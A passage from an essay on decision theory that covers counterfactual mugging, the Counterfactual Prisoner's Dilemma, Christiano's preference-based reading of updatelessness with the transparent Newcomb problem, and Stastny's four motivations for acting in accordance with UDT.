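In his exchange about Omega's game, Leong raised the stakes to show how strong the temptation to refuse could be. In his version, Omega wants your hand instead of $100, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads. His opponent still thought this a good trade, and compared it to giving up a hand to save someone who would risk great harm to save your life because she trusts you to do the same for her.

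That appeal works because the other person would return the favour. In Omega's game the self who saw heads can't return anything, since Omega never asks her for money. Leong and another forum writer, cousin_it, independently thought of a game in which she can. *Counterfactual Mugging* credits both of them with the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin out of your sight and tells you how it landed.
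2. Whichever way it landed, Omega asks you for $100.
3. Omega then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on being told the opposite result.

There are now four policies, because you have a decision to make on each side of the coin.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
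| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

Paying only on tails gives the same results as paying in Nesov's game, so the new game amounts to two counterfactual muggings, one in each direction. Anna's case for paying in Nesov's game relied on an average over both branches. Here, as the first two rows show, payers are still $9,900 ahead of refusers even if she ignores the heads column after seeing tails.

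The policy in the last row does best on heads, but people who look at the coin and then ask what is best from there end up in the second row. One reader, imagining the coin had landed heads, proposed to refuse while being a person who would have paid on tails, and so to collect $10,000 without giving up anything. On tails, the reader would have refused by the same reasoning, with "I would have paid on heads" as the excuse.

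cousin_it couldn't think of a game where the reverse happens and an agent that ignores the other branch is certain to end up with more. For games that respond only to what people would do, it is easy to show that there is none. If refusing gave a better result than paying on heads and also on tails, it would have the higher average too, however likely heads was. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest average, so it would refuse as well.

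### The side bet

cousin_it's other argument applies to Nesov's original game, where Omega asks for money only on tails. Suppose you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. A refuser bets some amount X on heads, so he wins X on heads and loses X on tails. If he prefers to bet on tails, X is negative, and if he doesn't bet, X is zero. A payer can then bet X − 5,050 on heads.

| | Result on heads | Result on tails |
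|---|---|---|
| Refuser | X | −X |
| Payer's bet | X − 5,050 | 5,050 − X |
| Payer's dealings with Omega | +10,000 | −100 |
| Payer's total | X + 4,950 | 4,950 − X |

The payer finishes $4,950 ahead of the refuser however the coin lands. If the refuser doesn't bet, the payer bets $5,050 on tails. On heads she gets $10,000 from Omega and loses $5,050 on the bet, and on tails she wins $5,050 and gives Omega $100. The bet moves money from her lucky branch to her unlucky one until she has $4,950 in both, the average that refusers are told to ignore. No refuser can finish ahead of a payer in both branches. Even-odds bets cancel out across the two branches, so a refuser's two results always add up to zero and a payer's to $9,900. The payer must therefore be ahead in at least one branch.

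The bet can also make the commitment worthwhile for someone who cares unequally about the two branches. Someone who has always counted a dollar on heads as worth half a dollar on tails would not commit herself to paying $100 on tails for a prize of $150 on heads, because she would see the policy as a loss. But if someone will take a further $125 bet at even odds, she can make the commitment and stake that amount on tails. She then gains $25 on heads (150 − 125) and $25 on tails (125 − 100), so she is better off however she weighs the branches.

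Leong doubted that the argument applied to the problem he cared about, because Nesov's player gets no warning, and anyone warned in time to bet could commit herself to paying. A player who knew only that someone was about to toss a coin would have no reason to bet $5,050 on tails, because she wouldn't know the terms of Omega's offer.

The bet also barely changes the later choice. If the payer has made it and the coin lands tails, she collects $5,050 before Omega asks for $100. Refusing leaves her with $5,050 instead of $4,950, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should refuse. If she had always been going to refuse, she would have lost $5,050 on heads, and the bet would have been a plain gamble. She placed it because she trusted herself to pay later, and Leong asks why she should honor that trust when doing so gains her nothing in her branch.

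### One dollar against a million

Leong later decided that his game wasn't as persuasive as he had hoped and changed the stakes. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would choose if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It explains all this to you, tells you how the coin landed and asks for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If it predicted that you would have refused, it inflicts $1 million of damage on you.

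People who always pay lose $1, and people who always refuse lose $1 million, whichever way the coin lands. Refusing saves $1 in the refuser's own branch but costs $1 million in the other. Because he would also refuse in the other branch, he loses $1 million in his own.

Leong argued against the assumption that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you observed something else. He calls this decision-theoretic consequentialism. Hammond based his defence of expected utility on a principle of this kind. Scott Garrabrant had said that every argument he knew for utility theory relies on the assumption or implies it, and that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon the theory. McClennen and Machina had attacked the same assumption with cases where ignoring the other branches makes a person drop her plan. Leong's example is less subtle because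 ignoring them costs her a million dollars.

The most persistent objector replied that he didn't care about the other side of the coin, because it didn't exist. He said no one would ever punish him, since any punishment depended on a self who never existed. That would be a good answer to Nesov's game, but it gets the rules of this one wrong. Although the other self is hypothetical, the prediction about him is real and sealed in an envelope in the objector's own world, and the damage happens there too. Another reader pointed out that the objector had just announced he would refuse in either case, so Omega could easily foresee it.

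Another commenter thought the new stakes had turned Omega's offer from a bribe in the first game into extortion in the second. Yudkowsky has argued that one should accept bribes but resist extortion, because giving in to extortion encourages more of it. Leong replied that we should assume nobody will ever find out, nothing you do could discourage Omega, and it will never do this again. Under those assumptions the case for resisting disappears, though readers who share Yudkowsky's instinct will find the first game a cleaner test.

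Paying can be better even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability *r*, a person who always pays expects to lose 1 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) dollars, and one who always refuses expects to lose 1,000,000 × *r*. Paying is better when *r* is above 50.00005 per cent, so Omega has to be only slightly better than chance. In the $100 game the threshold is 50.5 per cent. With a fallible Omega, payers do better on average within each branch, but no longer for certain. That average covers only possibilities that a person who has seen the coin still regards as open.

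### Whether either self makes a mistake

Paying on heads still doesn't benefit the person who saw heads. In the $100 game, her payment gets her counterfactual self $10,000, and her own winnings depend on whether that other self would have paid. If the other self would have paid, she gets $9,900 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. If the other self would have refused, she loses $100 by paying and gets nothing by refusing. She is $100 better off refusing in either case, yet both selves do far better if both pay than if both refuse. This is the prisoners' dilemma, except that the players are two versions of one person who can never both exist.

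Leong accepted this description. He pointed out that because the two selves see different things, one could cooperate while the other betrays her, and neither can persuade the other. He concluded that we should judge whole policies instead of single acts. He considered judging single acts except in dilemmas like this one, but thought that would be an unprincipled fudge.

A follower of CDT can accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion. Under standard game theory, two strangers who betray each other in an ordinary prisoners' dilemma haven't made a mistake, because neither could control what the other did. Similarly, the person who has seen heads can say that Omega made its prediction before asking her for anything, and that paying would have left her $100 poorer. If we separate the question of which kind of person it is better to be from the question of which choice is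 right, as MacAskill does, it would have been better to be a payer, but it is still right to refuse.

I find this defence less comfortable here than between strangers. Someone betrayed by a stranger can blame the stranger, but a refuser who has lost $10,000 can blame only another self who shares her values and way of deciding, and who acted exactly as she is acting now. She has to regret that the other self was so rational. That isn't contradictory, and Parfit's traveller similarly wished, in the desert, that he were less rational. But it is odd for a theory of good choices to give everyone reason to hope that her other selves don't follow it.

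Beth pays in this game for the same reason as before, provided that she values a dollar for her other self at more than a cent of her own. Two selves who care that much get $9,900 each, and two who don't care at all get nothing. Caring about the other self therefore leaves each with more money of her own. Before the toss, an agent who doesn't care about its other self has a strategic reason to want to start caring, whatever its other goals are, and Anna could recommend Beth's preferences on those grounds. After the toss, the recommendation comes too late for a follower of CDT, because changing her preferences on heads can't change what she would have done on tails.

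### Whether evidential decision theory already pays

A reader pointed out to cousin_it, however, that a follower of EDT, who treats her own choice as evidence, would pay in this game and collect the $10,000, because she and her counterfactual self are very much alike. After seeing heads, she still doesn't know what Omega predicted about tails. Suppose the other self would have paid with probability *p* if she pays now, and with probability *q* if she refuses. Paying is then worth 10,000 × *p* − 100, and refusing is worth 10,000 × *q*. She pays if *p* is more than one percentage point higher than *q*.

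The money at stake is in her own branch, unlike in Nesov's game, and she is in much the same position as someone facing the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

Leong replied that the two selves have seen different things, so their choices aren't necessarily linked. LessWrong's definition of the game makes this difference explicit, since Omega predicts what you would do if the coin had landed the other way *and* Omega had told you so. His critic compared this to a prisoners' dilemma between identical twins in rooms with different-coloured walls. The twins also see different things, but nobody would expect wall colour to make one cooperate and the other betray.

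Leong agreed, and proposed making the game uneven by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that a person who would pay on heads might not pay on tails. I doubt that this changes much. The self who sees tails now needs a difference of two percentage points instead of one, and someone deciding on principle whether to give up a small sum for $10,000 is likely to reach the same answer for both sums. The link would break only for someone whose way of deciding depended on the coin, such as a person who thinks tails is unlucky and never spends money after seeing it.

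Schwarz would reject the appeal to similarity. He thinks it insane to recommend cooperation even with an exact twin, so he would presumably refuse Omega in both games. But for anyone who accepts the appeal, Leong's game can prove much less. As Leong's critic put it, the player pays for her own benefit and doesn't need to care about her counterfactual self at all. In Nesov's game only the counterfactual self benefits, so she can pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's without contradicting herself. Leong's game fits what Demski had earlier called "all-upside" updatelessness, which makes you better off in the situation you are actually in. Nesov's fits what he called "mixed-upside" updatelessness, where the benefit goes to other possible selves.

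Leong conceded that paying in his game doesn't commit anyone to paying in Nesov's. He still thought it refuted the main objection to paying, which is that we should consider only the branches consistent with what we know. Whether it does depends on what ignoring the other branch involves. A follower of EDT who pays after seeing heads considers what she would have done on tails, because that is evidence of what Omega predicted, but she gives no weight to what she would have received there. People who disregard the first lose money in Leong's game. The agent in his original challenge disregarded only the second, and if it follows EDT, it collects its $9,900 in Leong's game and still refuses to pay Nesov's Omega.

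This agent also loses money in a version of the refined game where Omega opens the envelope before asking for the dollar. Whether or not you pay now, you lose $1 million if the prediction is that you would have refused, and you avoid that loss if it is that you would have paid. A follower of EDT keeps her dollar in either case, since her choice no longer tells her anything about the envelope. Omega foresees this however the coin lands, so she always sees a prediction that she would have refused and loses $1 million. Someone who always pays sees the other prediction and loses $1.

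Now every updateful agent is certain to do worse, whichever of the two standard theories it follows, and this is the sort of game Anna needed. But the payer's position has also changed, because she can read in the envelope that she is safe. She pays her dollar anyway, knowing that it can help only a self who saw the coin land the other way, whereas Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep it.

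## 2022: Christiano's argument that the difference lies in preferences

In July 2022 Paul Christiano posted an essay on LessWrong about an older game in which the player sees the result of the prediction before she chooses, as with Omega's opened envelope. He argued that the apparent differences between EDT and UDT are better explained as differences in what people want. He described this as one of the main ways his view of decision theory had changed over the previous few years. His essay remains the fullest statement of the preference reading.

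### Two boxes in plain view

The game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with smaller prizes than usual. You can see into two boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the big one holds either $10,000 or nothing. You may take either or both. A very accurate predictor has put $10,000 in the big box if and only if it predicted that you would never take the small box, whatever you saw in the big one.

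You might see a full box or an empty one, so there are four policies. If the predictor makes no mistakes, they turn out as follows:

| If the big box is full | If the big box is empty | What the predictor does | You leave with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Fills the big box | $10,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | Leaves the big box empty | $1,000 |
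| Take the small box | Leave the small box | Leaves the big box empty | $0 |
| Take the small box | Take the small box | Leaves the big box empty | $1,000 |

The second policy earns only $1,000 because Christiano's predictor considers what you would do on seeing an empty box as well as a full one. The policy still looks like common sense, since there seems to be no point in turning down $1,000 when the big prize has already gone. A comment under *coherent care*, a later essay in defence of UDT, recommends it for transparent boxes on the ground that anyone who sees an empty box is already off the path of the prediction. That is good advice if the predictor considers only what you would do on seeing a full box, because you would then collect $10,000.

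One reader thought that no such predictor could exist, because a spiteful player could always do the opposite of what it expected by taking both boxes if the big one was full and only the big one if it was empty. Others answered that the predictor considers what the player would do in both cases. The spiteful player would take both boxes if he saw that the big one was full, so the predictor is right to leave it empty, and the player then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

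If you look and see that the big box is empty, you can leave with either $1,000 or nothing, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking the $1,000. A follower of EDT would have preferred not to look. If she doesn't look, taking only the big box is good evidence that it is full, so she can expect about $10,000. Looking costs her about $9,000, even though it only gives her true information.

Christiano thought it far from obvious what you should do about the empty box if the predictor is accurate enough. He attributed this to ambiguity about what you want, which he illustrated by describing a creature with an unusual problem.

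### The creature that changes at midnight

The creature pursues its goals rationally during each day, but every midnight its goals change completely. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as it can, on Tuesday it works for joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it may want something else.

The creature makes no mistake when it drops Monday's project on Tuesday, because it no longer wants what it wanted on Monday. On Monday, though, it can foresee the change and would prevent it if it could. Calling the creature one agent or a series of daily agents is just a choice of wording.

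This bears on the argument from reflective consistency, which holds that a way of deciding is defective if it recommends its own replacement. The creature fails this test because on Monday it would like to rewrite itself. Yet there may be nothing wrong with how it decides on any given day. Christiano points out that on Tuesday the creature does not care about its own instability as such. The instability means that it will want to change itself, which is not the same as having a reason to help Monday's creature.

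Monday's creature may have other reasons to help Tuesday's. If it can predict what Tuesday's creature will do, it may prepare for Tuesday only if it expects something in return, and Tuesday's creature might then do well to be the kind that repays. One reader objected that this argument is itself updateless, because by Tuesday the creature can see how much help it received, and a follower of EDT who knows that has nothing to gain by repaying it. Christiano agreed that such cooperation works only for UDT agents or for agents unsure whether they exist in someone's imagination. He said that readers unsympathetic to UDT could ignore the passage, which he had included in case a defender of UDT accused the creature of working against itself. None of these reasons depends on the creature having the same body on both days, so they would apply equally to two strangers, one of whom acted before the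 other.

Another reader wondered how anyone could say the creature would be better off with fixed goals, when it would judge the result differently on Monday than on Tuesday. Someone replied that presumably whoever is acting at the time sets the standard. Christiano's argument needs much the same assumption, because an earlier self's standards can bind a later self only if the later self has some reason to adopt them.

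### The bell at eight o'clock

Christiano says he treats other possible versions of himself much as he would treat another person who happened to be a lot like him. In his example, at 7 a.m. he thinks a bell has a 50% chance of ringing at 8. If asked then whether the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears silence should stub his toe, he would have no preference. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would very strongly prefer that the other Paul stub his toe.

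The obvious objection is that only Paul's knowledge has changed. He cared all along about what happens to Paul, and at eight he found out which Paul was real. Christiano answers with a second case, in which someone duplicates him at 7 a.m. and sends the two copies to different cities. The bell will ring in only one city. Until eight, neither copy knows which city he is in, and neither minds which of them stubs his toe. Once a copy hears the bell, he minds a great deal. This change can't come from learning that the other Paul doesn't exist, because both are real before and after eight.

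A defender of the objection could reply that each copy cared about himself all along and only didn't know which copy he was. Christiano responds by considering Paul just before the copying, who knows exactly what is about to happen and cares about both future copies. Between the copying and the bell, Paul comes to care about only one of them.

The last remaining reply is that Paul only ever cared about whichever copy he was going to become. Christiano finds this very unpersuasive, because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy is "I". He also thinks that by this stage the dispute is about words, since Paul acts the same way whether we say that his preferences changed or that they stayed attached to "the real me" while the meaning of that phrase changed.

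The example of the two cities shows that a person's concern can narrow without any news about what exists. It doesn't quite show that this happens in the first case, with one Paul and one bell. A copy who hopes the other will stub his toe is choosing between two real pains. The single Paul who has heard the bell can say that he would be as kind as ever to the Paul who heard silence, if that Paul existed. Christiano relies on how similar the two changes feel, and on his view that nothing further distinguishes a change of belief from a change of concern.

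A participant in another online exchange gave an argument that supports his view. Suppose you care only about the real world and are sure that there is only one. Your later self will know more about that world and want the same things, so it is very puzzling that you would ever want to overrule its decision. If your values narrow each time you observe something, there is no puzzle, because you want to overrule your later self for the same reason that Monday's creature wants to overrule Tuesday's. A follower of MacAskill has another explanation: predictors reward certain kinds of people, so you can benefit from becoming someone who will later choose badly. But the follower would have to accept that it may be worth constraining a better-informed self with the same aims.

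One reader doubted that real updating looks anything like a change in preferences. People also learn to make better decisions and to survive, and that doesn't seem to change what they want. Christiano's claim was narrower than the one this reader objected to. He wrote that *most* of the behaviour he associates with being updateless is really about consistent preferences, and an updateless agent learns to play blackjack as well as anyone.

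### Back to the empty box

Christiano thinks someone who looks into the empty box is in the same position as the creature at midnight. Before she looked, she cared about all possible versions of herself in proportion to their probability. Once she sees the empty box, she stops caring about the versions who saw a full one. If she wants the money only for herself, she has a good case for taking the $1,000, because she will never experience both this empty box and the $10,000.

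The player would have much preferred to commit herself beforehand, and her earlier self would see the episode as a great tragedy. But Monday's creature would feel the same about Tuesday, and that gives Tuesday's creature no reason to make art. One difference is that the creature can't stop midnight from coming, whereas the player's values change because of what she sees, so she can prevent the change by keeping her eyes shut.

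Not everybody shared the intuition that you should take the small box. One reader preferred to think about Parfit's traveller in the desert, which he believed was the same problem, and there he felt that he should pay the driver. He described this as a handshake across time and possibility. But the traveller who has arrived home has already been rescued, so he corresponds to a player who sees a full box and leaves the other $1,000 alone. The equivalent of seeing an empty box would be a traveller whom the driver left in the desert and who is asked for the reward anyway. By Gauthier's later test, you should keep to a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than never having adopted it, which would justify the first payment but not the second.

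### Why an altruist may not change

Stubbed toes are a good test of selfish concern because only one person feels the pain. Christiano next replaces the toe with money that he would spend on making the world better. His preferences in the two-cities case now stay the same throughout. After hearing the bell, he is still willing to pay $1 so that the other Paul receives $2, because the other Paul can spend it just as well and Christiano doesn't mind which of them does the good.

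With only one city, even an altruist who has heard the bell might care only about people in the world where it rang, or also about people in the world where it didn't. Christiano reports that people's intuitions differ, and that for many it matters how the bell was set. They can imagine copies of themselves on distant worlds, or in other branches, who heard silence if the bell depended on objective chance, but not if it depended on a mathematical fact that nobody had worked out. He expects discussion to settle some of these disagreements, but he thinks everyone should accept that a mind could work either way, and he doesn't regard either kind of mind as less rational.

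Altruism therefore isn't enough to make a person updateless. The philanthropist who refused to give up 100 vaccinations on tails cared about everyone in her own world but nobody in the other. Christiano says most people feel at least somewhat inclined to choose as she did.

Christiano's own altruism stays steady partly because he is unsure whether he is real or simulated. Suppose the predictor works by running detailed simulations. There are then three versions of the player, one simulated with a full box in front of her, one simulated with an empty box, and one real. A player who sees an empty box may therefore be simulated, and Christiano puts the chance that she is real at 50 per cent. A selfish player still takes the $1,000, because if she is simulated, any benefit from leaving it goes to someone outside the simulation whom she doesn't care about. An altruist has a reason to leave it.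 If she would also leave it when the other box is full, then at those odds leaving it is worth an average of $5,000 to the world, while taking it is worth $1,000.

He extends this doubt beyond simulations. Whenever it matters what you *would* do if you saw something, you could suppose that a hypothetical version of you is seeing it. If so, you can never be certain from what you observe that you are in the real world. Someone who accepts this completely and has no indexical preferences will make the same choices under CDT, EDT and UDT, and Christiano says such a reader probably won't find his essay very interesting.

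Christiano himself goes roughly halfway. He thinks explicitly about his preferences over worlds that he "knows" don't exist, but he justifies this largely by saying he isn't sure whether those worlds are imaginary or whether someone in a real world is imagining him.

Christiano's position therefore differs slightly from Beth's, because she pays for someone she is certain does not exist, while his concern for other worlds rests partly on the chance that they are real. To the extent that he leaves the small box because of that chance, he is responding to his present evidence, as an updateful agent would. His essay clearly describes a mind that cares about worlds it is certain are not real, but he doesn't claim to have such a mind.

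### UDT without the argument from stability

Christiano concluded that he felt much less confused about updatelessness, though he expected that he was still wrong about big parts of decision theory. He was tentatively comfortable using UDT for now and didn't find the alternatives very appealing. He no longer found updating very plausible as a fundamental principle of decision theory. But he also thought reflective stability (his term for reflective consistency) provided only a weak argument for taking only the big box in the transparent game.

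Christiano can consistently adopt UDT while giving up the main argument for it, because an agent can keep its original probabilities, as UDT requires, and still take the small box if its concern has narrowed in the ordinary selfish way. He can use UDT's method for his altruistic preferences, which he thinks are roughly stable, and accept that his indexical preferences aren't. On his view, the fixed values in Dai's formula describe one kind of agent.

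In his earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, Christiano had explained the disagreement differently. He objected to treating CDT, EDT and UDT as successive steps and proposed two separate axes, one for causal versus evidential reasoning and one for updatelessness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, is on the causal side of the first and accepts updatelessness. Christiano thought the dispute over updatelessness was largely semantic, because people building AI want to know how a machine should decide, while philosophers want to know which act is right. He said hardly anyone disagrees about the answer to the builders' question once it is asked precisely. Even causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building an AI that follows CDT, because building one has bad consequences. Most of them would also agree that, if they could, they should stop doing what their theory calls right and become the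 kind of person who gets better outcomes.

That account is of little help to someone who already sees an empty box, since she and a philosopher can ask the same question in the same words. The essay explains how they could still disagree, since one may care about people who saw a full box and the other may not. Both accounts leave very little for either side to be wrong about, which makes it hard to show that refusers are irrational.

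The interview also contains a practical rule that is harder to reconcile with the essay. Christiano said that, as a first approximation, you should consider both the consequences of what you do and the consequences of other people having believed you would do it. He had found that this rule survives complicated analysis better than one would guess. Suppose a friend tells you a secret, and it would now be useful to repeat it. If people had expected you to repeat secrets, your friend wouldn't have told you, and under the rule that is a reason not to repeat it. But by the essay's reasoning, someone who cares only about his own future and has already heard the secret has no such reason to keep it, unless other people might find out. The rule suits someone who is worried about his reputation, or whose concern hasn't narrowed to his own future.

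### Stopping the change in advance

Dai's own account of selfish values included an agent whose concern narrows in this way. He asked Christiano what would happen once people had the technology to prevent this narrowing. Before being copied, Paul could alter his brain so that both copies would keep caring about each other. Dai asked whether Paul would do this, and whether he should.

Christiano said that, if it was possible, you would want to resolve to keep caring about your copies even after learning which one you are. He didn't think you would particularly want to undo changes to your values that had already happened, but he thought familiar decision-theoretic and moral arguments were strong enough in this case to make copies treat each other quite altruistically anyway.

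This brings strategy back into the argument, and Anna can fairly claim part of it. But strategy cannot help a player who did not act in time and now sees an empty box, and Christiano's refusal to rewind does not change her situation.

Dai also questioned whether an agent about to be copied should settle on a fair compromise among its future copies. The copies' preferences depend on what the agent does now. If it fixes its values, all the copies will want the same thing and have nothing to compromise about. The compromise could instead be among the copies that would have existed if the agent had not fixed its values, but Dai asked why those copies should have a say.

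Christiano was unsure whether preventing a change in your preferences is worthwhile unless it requires very little sacrifice, because your relationship to your past and future copies is complicated. He was more confident that if your preferences are going to turn into either A or B at random, it is worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead. To see why, using invented figures, suppose that tomorrow you will have one day's work to give, and a coin toss will decide whether you care only about cause A or only about cause B. A second toss will decide which cause would gain three units of benefit if you spent the day on it, and which would gain only one.

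| | Average benefit to A | Average benefit to B |
|---|---|---|
| You work for whichever cause you then care about | 1 | 1 |
| You care about both and work where you do most good | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Caring about both causes raises the expected benefit to each by 50%. Someone who is about to be copied already cares equally about both future copies. She can therefore achieve the compromise by not changing her values, which is why Christiano thought the case for keeping one's values fixed was unusually strong here.

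Another reader objected that if Monday's creature and Tuesday's are different agents, then Monday's locking in its own goals looks a lot like brainwashing someone into agreeing with you. Christiano broadly agreed. He thought a creature with inconsistent preferences should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects the values of others. He leaned towards being generous about how human values have drifted over past millennia, partly because we could have been in those people's place, and towards caution about changes of a sufficiently new kind. He didn't think the boxes raised this worry, because the player's present values are already a reasonable compromise among the people she might become. Keeping those values would let these people make trades that benefit them all.

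### Trades and gifts

A reader disagreed slightly about the trades, arguing that if all your possible future selves stand to gain from cooperating, they are probably similar enough to do so without fixed values. They only need to follow EDT, so that each treats her own cooperation as evidence that the others cooperate too. The main effect of fixing your values is that selves in a good position to help will make sacrifices for selves in a good position to receive, with your present self deciding how to weigh one against another. Some selves will predictably gain and others will lose. The reader still thought fixing your values seemed fine and good, but didn't think mutual gain accounted for much of it.

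The two games with Omega fit this division closely, since Leong's is a trade between the two selves and Nesov's is a gift from one to the other. As Anna might point out, even the gift is a gain in expectation for the person making the plan. But then the benefits that depend on fixing your values in advance are mostly those the losing self would refuse to provide if she could choose again.

### Making a luckier self more likely

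The same reader's other point was that fixing your values changes which future selves are likely to exist, and those selves may not care about that. A comment under the essay applies this to the boxes and corrects part of Christiano's account. Christiano describes the player at the empty box as having stopped caring about the versions of herself who saw a full one, as though leaving the small box would help them. But each of them already has her $10,000, so leaving the small box only makes it more likely that such a version exists.

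The commenter thought this was probably a nitpick, but it is a difference between the box problem and Omega's game. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and you would always leave the small box when the other box is full.

| | Omega's game | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The lucky self | Sees heads | Sees a full box |
| Her chance of existing, if you would make the sacrifice | 50% | 99% |
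| Her chance of existing, if you wouldn't | 50% | 1% |
| What she receives, if you would make the sacrifice | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| What she receives, if you wouldn't | $0 | $10,000 |

Beth's concern for her counterfactual self gives her a clear reason to pay Omega, because that self has money only if Beth's policy is to pay. At the empty box, the same concern gives her no reason to leave the small box, since her luckier self is equally rich under either policy. To leave it, she needs a different preference: that the world contain a lucky version of her instead of an unlucky one. Her values before she looked included that preference, because they weighted each version by its probability, and her policy changes the probabilities. But someone can care how a person fares without caring whether that person comes into existence.

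This also means that "I stopped caring" can be ambiguous. In Omega's game, learning that it was tails and becoming indifferent to what happens on heads lead to the same choices, because the chance of seeing tails is one half whatever the agent would do. Here the player's policy affects her chance of seeing an empty box. Let *c* be the value in dollars that she now puts on a full-box world, whoever gets what there. By the original probabilities, the two policies score:

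- leave the small box: 0.99 × *c* + 0.01 × 0
- take the small box: 0.01 × *c* + 0.99 × 1,000

At *c* = 0 she takes the $1,000. If *c* is above about 1,010, she leaves it, even though she doesn't care how anyone in a full-box world fares. An agent that has updated takes the $1,000 whatever *c* is, because it gives full-box worlds no probability. So in this game, learning that the box is empty and ceasing to care about full-box worlds no longer always lead to the same choice.

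Christiano acknowledged in the essay that people might have preferences about their own existence, or about being in a simulation, but said that these add subtleties without changing his basic conclusion. He is right about the player he had in mind, who cares only about her own future experiences and puts no value on a world in which someone else saw a full box. His broader claim also holds, and the example may even strengthen it, because the player's right choice in it depends on a preference that hardly anyone has thought about.

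### What the simulation is for

The remaining objection concerns the altruist who leaves the small box because she may be in the predictor's simulation. One reader pointed out that she assumes she knows the simulation's purpose. Perhaps a predictor is running it to set up the opposite game, in which the real player finds $10,000 only if the simulated one *takes* the $1,000. If she left the small box, the real player would then miss the prize. The altruist therefore needs a probability that she is simulated and a view about how her choice affects the world outside the simulation. If she thought the two purposes equally likely, the big prizes would roughly cancel out and she might as well take the $1,000.

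The reader admitted that this sounded a bit silly, and asked whether the purpose described in the problem must always be the likelier one. In Christiano's game, there is good reason to think it is likelier, because the player has been told about a predictor that wants to know what she would do at an empty box and has heard nothing about anyone playing the reverse game. The same difficulty arose for counterfactual mugging with No-mega, who pays people for refusing Omega.

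The objection is stronger against the wider doubt that Christiano uses to support his concern for other worlds. A player who suspects that she is inside a predictor's simulation has some idea of what the predictor will do with her answer, but someone who suspects only that somebody in a real world is thinking about him doesn't know who is doing so or why. He can't tell whether a sacrifice would help anyone there, and without some view on that, the suspicion gives him no more reason to leave the $1,000 than to take it.

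## 2023: four reasons to pay and the cases that separate them

Someone who leaves the $1,000 because she may be in a simulation has a different reason from someone who leaves it to benefit a version of herself that she is certain doesn't exist. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Julian Stastny, 2023) sorts the reasons for updateless choices into four kinds and looks for the cases where each no longer applies.

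He was interested in people who are not updateless already. To a first approximation, the updateless choice is a bad one by the lights of the person who has to make it, so it won't help to tell her that UDT recommends it. Stastny assumed that she has no indexical preferences, which leaves out the selfish agents whose concern narrows, and that she starts with some view about how to decide, such as wanting to cause good outcomes. After Omega's coin lands tails, she might have any of these thoughts:

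- I committed myself in advance to acting as I would have wanted to commit, and that means paying.
- I care what happens in the world where the coin landed heads.
- Omega may be simulating me to make its prediction, in which case my paying earns the real me $10,000.
- Every theory that tells me to refuse has gone wrong somewhere else, so I follow UDT.

In Nesov's original game, all four reasons lead her to pay, given the right background. In four other situations, some of them lead her to pay and others don't. She may meet Omega before she has had a chance to commit herself, which Stastny calls being "born into" the problem. Omega may have made its prediction before she committed herself. It may have used a digit of pi that she has since worked out. Or it may have predicted her by simulating a version of her with different goals.

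| Reason for paying | No chance to commit | Prediction came before the commitment | Digit of pi, now known | Simulated copy has other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing commitment | Refuses | Pays if she began with EDT, refuses if she began with CDT | Pays if she committed before she knew the digit | Pays if the copy inherits the commitment |
| Concern for other worlds | Pays under EDT, refuses under CDT | Pays under EDT, refuses under CDT | Refuses, unless Omega bet the other way in some world | Pays under EDT, refuses under CDT |
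| May be a simulation | Pays | Pays | Pays only if she may be the victim of a faked proof | Refuses under CDT |
| Rejects the alternatives and adopts UDT | Pays | Pays | Depends on her starting probabilities | Pays if the copy follows the same policy |

Stastny does not spell out every entry. The others follow from how he describes the reasons.

### One commitment for every problem

An agent can't list all the strange games she might one day face, but she can cover them with a single commitment. She commits to always act as she would have committed to act if she had known about the problem when she made the commitment. Forum writers call the resulting agent "Son of X", where X is the theory she followed at that time, as in "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT".

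When Omega asks for the $100, such an agent pays because she committed to paying. She doesn't need an opinion about whether the person who saw heads exists. But she must have been able to bind herself, and must have done so before Omega reached her.

The theory she started from also matters. Suppose Omega studies you in March and predicts whether you would pay. In April, unaware of this, you make the general commitment. In May, Omega tosses the coin, sees tails and explains what happened. What would you have wanted in April?

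A follower of CDT deciding in April whether to commit to paying can't affect a prediction made in March. Let *m* be the probability that the prediction was favourable. On average, she gets 0.5 × 10,000 × *m* − 0.5 × 100 if she commits to paying and 0.5 × 10,000 × *m* if she commits to refusing. Paying loses $50 on average whatever *m* is, so Son of CDT refuses. A follower of EDT would treat her April commitment as evidence about the March prediction. If Omega is reliable, she could expect $4,950 if she commits to paying and nothing if she commits to refusing, so Son of EDT pays. LessWrong's entry on UDT adds that a follower of EDT need not see her choice as evidence about Omega's simulation. The usual statement of the problem assumes that she does.

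*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an extreme version of the same difficulty, in which a predictor reads your genes at birth. Every commitment you make then comes too late by CDT's standards. You have to imagine choosing your genes before you were born to find a commitment that would have helped.

This is awkward for Anna, who thinks that any agent should pay, regardless of its goals. Two people with the same goals can make the same commitment on the same day and still treat Omega differently in May. If agents should pay because they committed to it, how updateless an agent should be depends on when it committed and which theory it held at the time.

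### Why concern doesn't move a follower of CDT

Stastny's analysis shows that Beth needs both to care about her counterfactual self and to think that her choice bears on what that self receives.

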